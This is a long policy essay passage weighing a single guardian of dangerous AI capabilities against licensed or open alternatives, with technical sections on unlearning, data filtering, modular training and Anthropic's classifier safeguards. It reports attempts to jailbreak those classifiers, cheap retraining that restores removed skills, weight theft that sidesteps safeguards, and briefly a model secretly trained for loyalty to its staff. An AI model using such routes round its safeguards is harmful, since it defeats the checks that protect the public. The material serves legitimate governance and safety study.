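Chapter 18 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* makes the general argument for giving a guardian wide powers. Whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, so whoever must keep the peace must also judge what threatens it and act before the threat matures. These powers depend on each other. A sovereign who gives up the army can't enforce the courts' judgments, and one who gives up taxation can't pay the army. Hobbes even includes the power to decide which doctrines people may teach, since opinions lead to actions. The ban on teaching certain AI research relies on a similar power.

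In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns rulers against accepting less power than peace requires in order to get the crown. When they later need that power and take it back, they look like wrongdoers, and their subjects rebel. Supporters of a wide mandate can make the same argument against a body that starts with control over only four dangerous capabilities. If a fifth appears, the body must either ignore it or claim a power that its members never granted. In the same chapter, Hobbes argues against holding a sovereign to the law, because whoever judged the sovereign would be the real sovereign.

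Constitutions that divide powers are the obvious test of Hobbes's argument. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry, arguing that a strike would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this. He returned the mills the same day, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed. Truman was responsible for defence and had judged what it required, but a court without soldiers or money of its own overruled him. This didn't make the court sovereign, because it could decide only the cases that others brought and relied on others to carry out its rulings. Hobbes overlooked the possibility that each power might depend on the rest, with no one at the top.

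American history also includes a case that supports him. In 1860 and 1861, eleven states declared that they had left the Union. The two sides recognized no common judge on that question, and war settled it. Divided powers seem to hold while people agree on who decides disputes, and Washington and Beijing have no judge they both accept.

MIRI's draft, surprisingly, has no Hobbesian sovereign at the top. The US and China would govern through an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each would keep its own army and spies. For much of the draft, the need for consensus does no harm. If the two disagree about a training run above 10²² FLOP, the run doesn't happen. Consensus matters more when a limit needs tightening. The head of the coalition's technical body can lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If research kept improving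 at the old rate and the council stayed deadlocked for three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

Hobbes's better argument, which reasons from ends to means, justifies broad powers only when the goal requires them. A coalition trying to stop superintelligence everywhere may well need control of chips and research, and MIRI's draft agreement goes as far as cyber or military attacks on facilities that are building it, including in countries outside the agreement. Keeping pathogen design out of public hands is a smaller task that requires less power.

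### What the wider limits would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without the benefits of better general models for as long as the halt lasted, the US would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than MAGIC's one laboratory. Under the compute body, companies and governments would lose the freedom to run advanced models privately. Aguirre's proposal would sacrifice the least, mainly the profits from replacing workers wholesale and whatever only a fully autonomous general system could achieve. He expects tools to deliver most of the other benefits, including new medicines and faster science.

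In his note for Forethought, MacAskill objects that blanket limits also stop helpful capabilities. MIRI's exceptions only partly answer this objection. Officials could recognise and exempt a cancer-screening model, but the tools MacAskill most wants, for forecasting, policy advice and negotiation, rely on the same broad reasoning that MIRI's draft tries to keep from advancing.

But he wants these tools mainly so that people can keep up with an explosion in AI capabilities, which a successful halt would prevent. His objection is therefore strongest if a secret project evades the halt. Law-abiding countries would then have spent years without better forecasting and defences while that project went on improving its AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail in this way and say that it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work. Anyone who thinks alignment is very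 hard should probably still prefer the halt, since a narrow monopoly would build the kind of AI they fear. For those more worried about terrorists with pathogens, the halt would sacrifice a great deal and still not cover small specialist models.

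## The case against any exclusive holder

The MacAskill, MIRI and MAGIC proposals differ on how much of AI to restrict, but each would give one body or coalition final authority over the restricted part. Their critics prefer several holders, or none, because a single holder may abuse its position or fail.

### One Western project or several

Forethought, which published MacAskill's plans, also published one of the more careful comparisons. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs merging all Western AGI development into one project against leaving several companies to compete. The merged project would be a monopoly on all frontier AI in the West, but the paper's three considerations (racing, the security of the weights and the concentration of power) also matter for a narrower monopoly.

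Companies that fear a rival will overtake them have less time for safety. A merger would remove most of that pressure within the West, though teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation could also slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also help safety, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem responsible. Forethought doesn't know whether a merger would make the United States and China race more or less. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and pooling their chips would extend the lead to twelve. The project could then pause for most of a year at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. But China might merge its own projects in response and close the gap, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find a pause hard to defend.

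It is just as unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on them, probably with help from the US government. But it would also be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources and a strong motive to steal them.

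A sole project would concentrate power, and this is the only effect whose direction is clear. It would have no rival with the expertise to notice if its staff secretly trained a model to be loyal to them, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the US government, because a president can follow one project more easily than five. Its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or require it to share its models with companies that resell them, but it would obey such rules only while somebody could make it, whereas a competing company has to sell good products to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its charter.

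Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would be bad on balance because of this concentration of power. It says more firmly that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than which one is chosen.

A supporter of monopoly could reject two of the judgements behind that guess. The first is that the US government could protect several companies well enough. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so security depends on the most careless holder. The second is that misaligned AI is less of a danger than dictatorship. The researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and they admit that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable and would hardly accept one slightly lower. If one badly aligned system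 is enough to cause catastrophe, each extra developer adds another chance of drawing it from Bostrom's urn, and competition helps only with mistakes that somebody notices in time.

MacAskill's narrow mandate partly avoids the objection about power, because outside companies would still sell most kinds of advanced AI. But if only the holder may use automated researchers to improve its models, everyone else's models will fall further behind, and outsiders will become less able to check what the holder is doing.

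Forethought disagrees with people who favour a well-designed monopoly because they expect competition to end in one anyway. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also force a leader to share, and one suggestion is to make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective FLOP of its best one ("effective" means adjusted for better algorithms). A leader whose best model took 10²⁸ effective FLOP would have to sell one that took 10²⁷, which would limit its lead. Selling weights would also put powerful models in more data centres, where more people could steal them.

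### Resilience instead of restriction

Even an honest and competent monopolist might make the world less safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they want governments to reject nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

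Critics doubt that restricting dangerous AI capabilities can work for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. The rules would have to become harsher to have the same effect. Critics also think that restriction creates single points of failure. If thousands of services rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a country relies on one holder to keep a capability out of the wrong hands, it may have no other defence when the weights leak. When only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

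Limiting a monopoly to the most dangerous capabilities largely answers the objection about shared flaws, since many companies would still sell ordinary models. The objection about leaks remains, because a leak is worst when nobody outside has prepared for the capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm they do cause. Suppliers of synthetic DNA who screen their orders can stop a terrorist from making a virus, whether the instructions came from a stolen model, a legal one or a textbook. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They point out that automatic tools have been finding software flaws on a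 superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, and after it gave up, encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why a lasting restriction on a dangerous capability would become very intrusive. If bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, inspectors would start by guarding enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Unlike nuclear technology, AI does develop this way, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to match.

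She would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", time to repair critical software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She supports lengthening it by keeping new models private for a while. But the buffer may be short. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by only six to nine months.

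Toner's argument is therefore compatible with a monopoly that ends when the defences are ready, and it doesn't apply equally to every capability on MacAskill's list. The ability to make a known pathogen is a fixed level of capability that gets cheaper to reach over time. With automated AI research, much of the danger depends on who is furthest ahead, and regulators can monitor the largest clusters for longer than they can monitor everyone who has a good graphics card. Toner also says that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast, and that her argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control.

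The main weakness of resilience is that it needs funding. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while AI was making attacks easier. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also needs legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not known for providing, whereas the president can restrict a company alone. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Their earlier essay also accepts that open models and competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend openness and competition only with caution and a willingness to change course.

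A government can restrict dangerous capabilities and also build resilience to them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which they expect to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. A government that did both would have a second defence if the monopoly failed. But it would need to pay for resilience while the monopoly still seemed to be working, when the public would see the least reason for the spending.

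### Spreading the means of defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to be able to protect themselves even if no one good is in charge. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't give a central authority more power. He shares some of Hobbes's premises and expects that, when attack is easy, people will either live in constant danger or have a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. Making defence easier would remove the need for that protector.

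His example is a new virus in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from public instructions. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that number and masks and staying at home prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each case leads to

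3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

new ones. A hundred initial cases would then grow to about a thousand in total before the outbreak ended, and it wouldn't matter who had designed the virus. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The defence depends on equipment that most buildings don't have, however, and a monopoly on pathogen design might be what buys the time to install it.

Buterin also distrusts central authorities because they are often the source of the danger. He mentions the possibility that government-funded virus research caused the Covid pandemic, and he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any AI rules they pass. A public monopoly could well amount to such an exemption.

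Yet he would keep one central control in reserve in case liability proved too weak. Industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. In an emergency, this would be used to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so the three bodies couldn't favour an ally or exempt an army. But any one of them could halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, so a scheme meant to avoid concentrating power would still give each body a great deal of it. He considers both liability and the pause temporary, because whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later.

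### Self-restraint and lawsuits

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Daniel Lyons (2026) doubts that governments need to approve AI models at all. In April 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover and exploit serious software flaws. No law required the company to hold the model back, but it did, and it gave a small group of companies access so that they could improve their defences. Lyons thinks reputation and profit will usually encourage such care, and that lawsuits will punish companies that don't take it. Licensing would add costs that a new competitor, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps couldn't afford.

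Later events partly support him. Anthropic released Fable, the public version, on 9 June. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon warned the White House three days later that users could get around its safeguards. One company had noticed another's mistake, as the defenders of competition would predict, but only after the release. Anthropic's caution also didn't bind other companies, and the public is still exposed if nine of ten companies able to build a dangerous model hold back but the tenth does not.

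Lawsuits give a company too little incentive to prevent damage greater than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one in a thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a court can take at most the whole company, so the owners' expected loss is only $500 million. They would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, although the public would gain ten times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also oppose licensing, note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Buterin would extend liability to the owners of computers that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe, so that more people have a reason to secure their computers. That would help with prevention, but people learn from lawsuits only after harm has happened, and even one engineered plague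 would be too many.

### Several licensed holders

As a middle option between a monopoly and an open market, a government could license several developers to hold a dangerous capability and have outsiders audit them. Forethought suggests a version in which companies need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. MacAskill's permission system would come close to this if his project let trusted companies automate AI research instead of reserving that work for itself.

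| Benefit of a monopoly | What several licensed holders keep |
|---|---|
| No race between holders | A slower race, if one body approves each step |
| Few copies of the weights | More copies, though every holder must meet the same security standard |
| Few organisations to inspect | Most of it, while licences are scarce |
| One operator that can make a mistake | Little, though rivals can notice each other's mistakes |

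In return, customers can change supplier, and the work can continue if one holder loses its licence. The arrangement depends on whether the auditors can see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' safety and security claims, and that in several respects AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food or company accounts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptably low.

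The US already has something like the licensing half. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable for a time, and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. One office decides what several developers may release, by criteria it hasn't published. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that such an office could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. Licensing can recreate the concentration of power it was meant to avoid unless the licensor is also limited. The Center, a think tank, would let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure,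 court review and possibly a congressional override. Narayanan and Kapoor favour having several regulators, perhaps in competition, though developers might then look for the most lenient one.

The case for several holders is probably strongest for finding software flaws, because hospitals, banks and water companies all need the capability and a single supplier could become a bottleneck. Few people have a legitimate need to design dangerous pathogens, so a second or third holder would add a risk of theft or error with little benefit. Automated AI research is harder to judge. Several holders might race each other and cause a disaster, but a sole holder could get so far ahead that no outsider could tell whether it was being careful.

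## Can dangerous capabilities be separated from general ones?

Under these proposals, one body or several licensed companies would hold a dangerous capability, and everyone else would have strong AI without it. Engineers would have to build models that are good at most things and bad at a few. The evidence on hacking suggests this is hard. Experiments on small models are more encouraging, at least for subjects that depend on particular facts.

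### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview, the general-purpose model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write code to exploit them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

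Their clearest comparison uses the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the test consisted of 250 attempts without some of the browser's usual defences, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. It also reproduced 83% of the more than 1,500 known flaws in the CyberGym collection, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

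The model's general ability jumped too. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index, and that index's upward trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where one places the bend. The uncertainty is large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in a similar way and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the past trend in cyber skill, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. That comparison doesn't show whether hacking improved faster than other abilities. But both indices rose sharply with the same model, as one would expect if general ability brings hacking skill with it, though one model can't prove this. General ability also includes programming, which is much closer to hacking than translation is.

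It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. A monopoly on this capability would therefore have had to include models that were on sale before Mythos Preview.

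### Leaving hacking out of the training

A developer could try to keep a model below a capability limit by not teaching it the restricted skill. Anthropic tried this while training Opus 4.7, experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber ability, ITPro reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking but more capable overall. This is a hopeful sign that a frontier model can improve generally without getting better at hacking, but the two versions differed little in general ability.

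The next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are a harder test. Anthropic avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, compares both models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The testers switched off all safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
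| Targets it took over completely, out of about 830 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 wrote about six times as many Firefox exploits as its predecessor without deliberate training in writing exploits. A company that had left hacking out of training in good faith would still have ended up with a model that was good at hacking, and MacAskill's prohibition would punish the company for that accident.

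The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is more encouraging. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often but is much worse at turning them into attacks, and defenders mostly need to find flaws. This may be partly because Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. But Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that model size also matters, because larger models gain most on the hardest tasks. If so, the gap partly reflects how large Anthropic chose to make Opus 5, and rule-makers could not count on it to last.

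### Keeping a subject out of the data

Another approach is to train a model normally and then remove the unwanted skill, which researchers call unlearning. This usually fails because the model uses much of the same internal machinery for harmless and hazardous work in the same field, so removing the hazardous skill also damages the model's ability to do harmless work. A little further training can also bring the hazardous skill back.

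In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) reduces the damage by recording the patterns of internal activity a model uses for harmless questions and allowing only changes that don't affect them. On two open models of 3 to 4 billion weights, accuracy on matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6% or above. But accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first model lost about an eighth of its margin over guessing and the second about half.

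Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning the subject. A classifier scores each document, the developer discards those above a chosen score, and the model trains on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the hazardous material, but that 56% of what it flagged was harmless.

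In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a useful article may contain only a few dangerous sentences. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. A small classifier labels every token in the training text. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them.

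The placeholder version worked much better than document filtering. At the largest model size Rathi and Radford tested, it left the model no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

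A filter has to catch nearly everything, however, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French in 2019 from stray phrases in English documents. Filtering also affects only what a model learns in training. Somebody could still paste a virology paper into a request or connect the model to a search engine, and a strong general model might use that information effectively.

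### Giving a subject its own removable part

Shilov and colleagues try to limit the harm from text that a filter misses. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer of the model for the unwanted subject. What happens next depends on the label of each piece of text:

- If it is clearly about the subject, training adjusts only the reserved part.
- If it is clearly about something else, the engineers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
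- If the label is uncertain, the whole model trains as usual.

At the end of training, the engineers set the reserved part to zero. The method tolerates labeling mistakes because a mislabeled passage mostly changes the part that already deals with its subject, and that part is later deleted. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text.

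Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) go further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by making the parts optional. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject alongside the main block in every layer. During training, virology text passes through the main block and the virology module. This text always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the shared parts of the model. With ordinary text, the engineers occasionally switch on a random module so that the main block learns to work equally well with or without it.

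An operator could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. A single training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of abilities, whereas data filtering needs a separate model for each combination.

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model is as good at it as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. They first tried GRAM on children's stories, in a model with 26 million weights. The model averaged 0.95 on the topics they kept and scored 0.61 on stories about a deadline, one of the topics they removed. A model that had never trained on such stories scored 0.65 on them. Neither score is close to zero, presumably because writing a story about a deadline mostly takes general storytelling skills, which remain when the topic is removed.

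They then used real text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in the rare programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching data filtering. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the loss on removed subjects increased, while the loss on everything else stayed small.

| Method | Subject removed | Largest model (weights) | Cost | Resistance to retraining |
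|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Over 8% of the training text | Ten times that of the best safeguards added after training |
| Token filtering | Medicine | 1.8 billion | No noticeable loss on exams in other subjects | Ten times that of a leading unlearning method |
| Gradient masking | Biology | 254 million | Training on general knowledge slows by 6% | Recovery takes 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
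| GRAM | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | Small loss on general text | Close to that of data filtering, against an attacker with 0.5 million tokens |

The last column matters because anyone who owns or steals a model can train it further. The 92 million tokens needed to undo gradient masking sound like a lot. But by the rule of six operations per weight per token, this retraining takes

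6 × (2.54 × 10⁸) × (9.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about 140 seconds on one H100 chip at the speed used earlier for MIRI's limits. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, but a government or a large company could probably afford it. Roland and colleagues say openly that their test assumes a limited attacker, and that with enough data even filtered models should partly recover. The attacker would still need the right text, so whoever enforced a monopoly might have to guard the discarded data as well as the models.

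A company that filters its data never creates the dangerous capability, but one that uses GRAM creates it and keeps it in a detachable module. A mandate for a narrow monopoly would therefore have to make the second company destroy the module or hand it over. Inspectors would then have to check that no copy remained and that too little of the capability had leaked into the shared parts of the model to matter.

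### Drawing the line between users

Anthropic's trusted access is a much simpler method, since Fable and Mythos share one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists four kinds of request that Fable's new classifiers look for:

- cybersecurity,
- biology and chemistry,
- attempts to distil the model's abilities into another model,
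- work that would accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems for pre-training or designing AI chips.

When a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's apps tell the user about the switch. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber safeguards, which its system card describes. A probe checks the model's internal activity during every exchange. If the probe detects something suspicious, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

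The safeguards did well in early tests. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable made no progress on the tasks when nobody tried to get around the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

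Anthropic achieved this reliability by making the safeguards less precise. In biology and chemistry, it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it sent most requests in both fields to the weaker model. The restriction covers cancer research as well as work on plague. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) reports complaints that the safeguards made Fable less useful for coding, cybersecurity, some biological research and AI development.

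Anthropic narrowed its cyber restrictions for Opus 5 in July. Users may now search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program that its owner normally has. The classifiers still block exploit writing and the search for flaws in finished programs, which is more useful to attackers. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable. If that reduction applies to sessions, and just under 5% of Fable sessions were affected, fewer than 1% of Opus 5 sessions would be (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%). So developers can narrow this kind of restriction substantially without retraining anything, and they can also widen it overnight.

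Requests that fall back go to Opus 4.8, which CyberScoop pointed out also has impressive cyber skills, useful for both attack and defence. In practice, Anthropic is restricting the capabilities that its best model has and an older one lacks, so what counts as "dangerous" changes whenever it replaces the older model.

The main difficulty with using the Fable design for a monopoly is that it restricts which users can reach the dangerous capability but leaves the capability with the company. Anthropic concedes in its system card that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos. And if a treaty gave one body sole control of those abilities, no other company could own Fable, however good its classifiers were. A company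 could at most resell access to the monopolist's model.

### Which capabilities separate best

Biology looks like the best candidate for separation. Making a known pathogen requires particular facts and laboratory procedures, and a filter can recognise text that contains them. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found it good at mastering the literature and combining knowledge from different fields, but the chemists among them saw it struggle to produce approaches that went beyond the published work on threats. If the danger comes mostly from published knowledge, withholding the publications from a model should help.

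Other results suggest that dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from general ones. In the virus-shell test mentioned earlier, which used unpublished data, Anthropic's strongest models beat models built specifically for work on proteins, using general biological reasoning alone. To prevent this, a filter might have to remove much of molecular biology, including the knowledge needed for gene therapy.

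In another exercise, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each teamed up with an expert in using AI and planned a defence of rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Six teams is a very small sample, and the exercise doesn't show whether the model's help came from facts in its training data or from reasoning. Filtering that data would help a great deal in the first case and much less in the second. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. A filter is therefore more likely to stop a model from helping with known pathogens than with new ones.

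The example of Opus 5 suggests that hacking is harder to separate from general capabilities. GRAM's cybersecurity module is only weak evidence to the contrary, because it learned from research papers and was tested on how well the model predicted similar text. A model that hadn't learned from those papers might not know the names of common attacks, but it could still read a program closely and notice the programmer's mistakes, which any good programming assistant has to do. Separating the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it is more promising, although Opus 5's 131 Firefox exploits show that this separation is still far from complete.

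None of these experiments tried to remove code-breaking. A filter could discard papers about attacks on encryption, but the attacks use number theory and algebra that mathematicians need for other purposes. A model good at finding proofs could probably rediscover some of the attacks, so removing code-breaking is likely to be more like removing hacking than removing biology.

Automated AI research is the hardest dangerous capability to separate because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents the model as one for daily use at half the price of Fable, yet the system card rates it about equal to Mythos 5 in AI research. In one test, a model has to speed up already efficient code for training a language model. Opus 5 made the code 14 times faster on average, and Anthropic counts a fourfold gain as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.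 Software companies also want assistants that can make slow programs fast. Lisp was easy to isolate because few people use it, but AI researchers use the same languages and tools as the rest of the software industry.

The skills these models still lack as researchers are even more general. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, but judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Developers want to fix those faults for customers in medicine and law, and each fix would also make the model a better AI researcher. Anthropic's classifier for AI development avoids this problem by covering only a few activities specific to frontier training. The classifier may slow a competitor, but it leaves the underlying ability in the model.

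### What remains untested at frontier scale

All the removal experiments used small models. GRAM's largest had 5 billion weights, and developers who want the most from a given amount of computation use roughly 20 tokens of text per weight, which makes 100 billion tokens. The training run would have taken about

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is too small for MIRI's inspectors to monitor, and less than 1/300,000 of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which the monopoly in MacAskill's draft treaty begins.

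Filtering and GRAM both removed more as the models grew, which is a favourable trend. But models of this size mostly reproduce what they have learned. A frontier model might be able to work out what the developer left out, and small models can't reason well enough to test that. The experiments also measured only how well models predict text or answer questions. None gave a filtered model tools and several days to complete a project, as a dangerous user would.

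A convincing test would need two frontier models that differed only in whether their training text included a subject such as virology. Teams of biologists would attempt the same long tasks with each model, and other teams would try to restore the missing skill by retraining the model that lacked it. Few developers would pay for a second training run just for this test. GRAM could make the comparison much cheaper, because testers could use a single model and switch its virology module on for one group and off for the other.

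## Does a limited mandate spread to all frontier AI?

Suppose a government had given one body control over every model that turns known browser flaws into working exploits more than half the time. In April 2026, Anthropic had one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. By July it also had Opus 5, which it sells for everyday work, so the body's power would have grown without any change to its mandate.

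Mandate expansion is the spread of a limited power to matters it wasn't created for. It can happen because the listed capability appears in every strong model, because better algorithms force a regulator to keep lowering a training threshold, or because the body that enforces the boundary also sets it.

### A capability that every strong model has

How far a mandate spreads as models improve depends on whether its boundary is fixed or moves with the field. A fixed boundary covers more models in each generation, until it includes the whole frontier and eventually cheap models too. A moving boundary might cover only abilities well beyond those of models already on sale. The mandate would then apply to a few leading models at a time and later stop applying to them, but it would also stop restricting each capability once that capability had spread.

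Giving up control is probably bearable for software flaws, because owners can use the delay to repair their programs. It is much worse for pathogen design, because people stay vulnerable to a known virus until somebody installs filters and makes vaccines. A mandate over biology therefore needs a fixed boundary, and developers could probably stay below it by filtering their training data.

For automated AI research, a fixed boundary would soon cover every good programming assistant. A moving boundary suits this capability better because it would follow whoever is furthest ahead.

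### A threshold that has to fall

MacAskill's draft treaty starts the monopoly at 10²⁷ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer can get the same model two years later with

10²⁷ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and a regulator who wants to catch the same capability must lower the trigger to match. After about 6.3 years the trigger would reach 10²⁴, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban most training outright.

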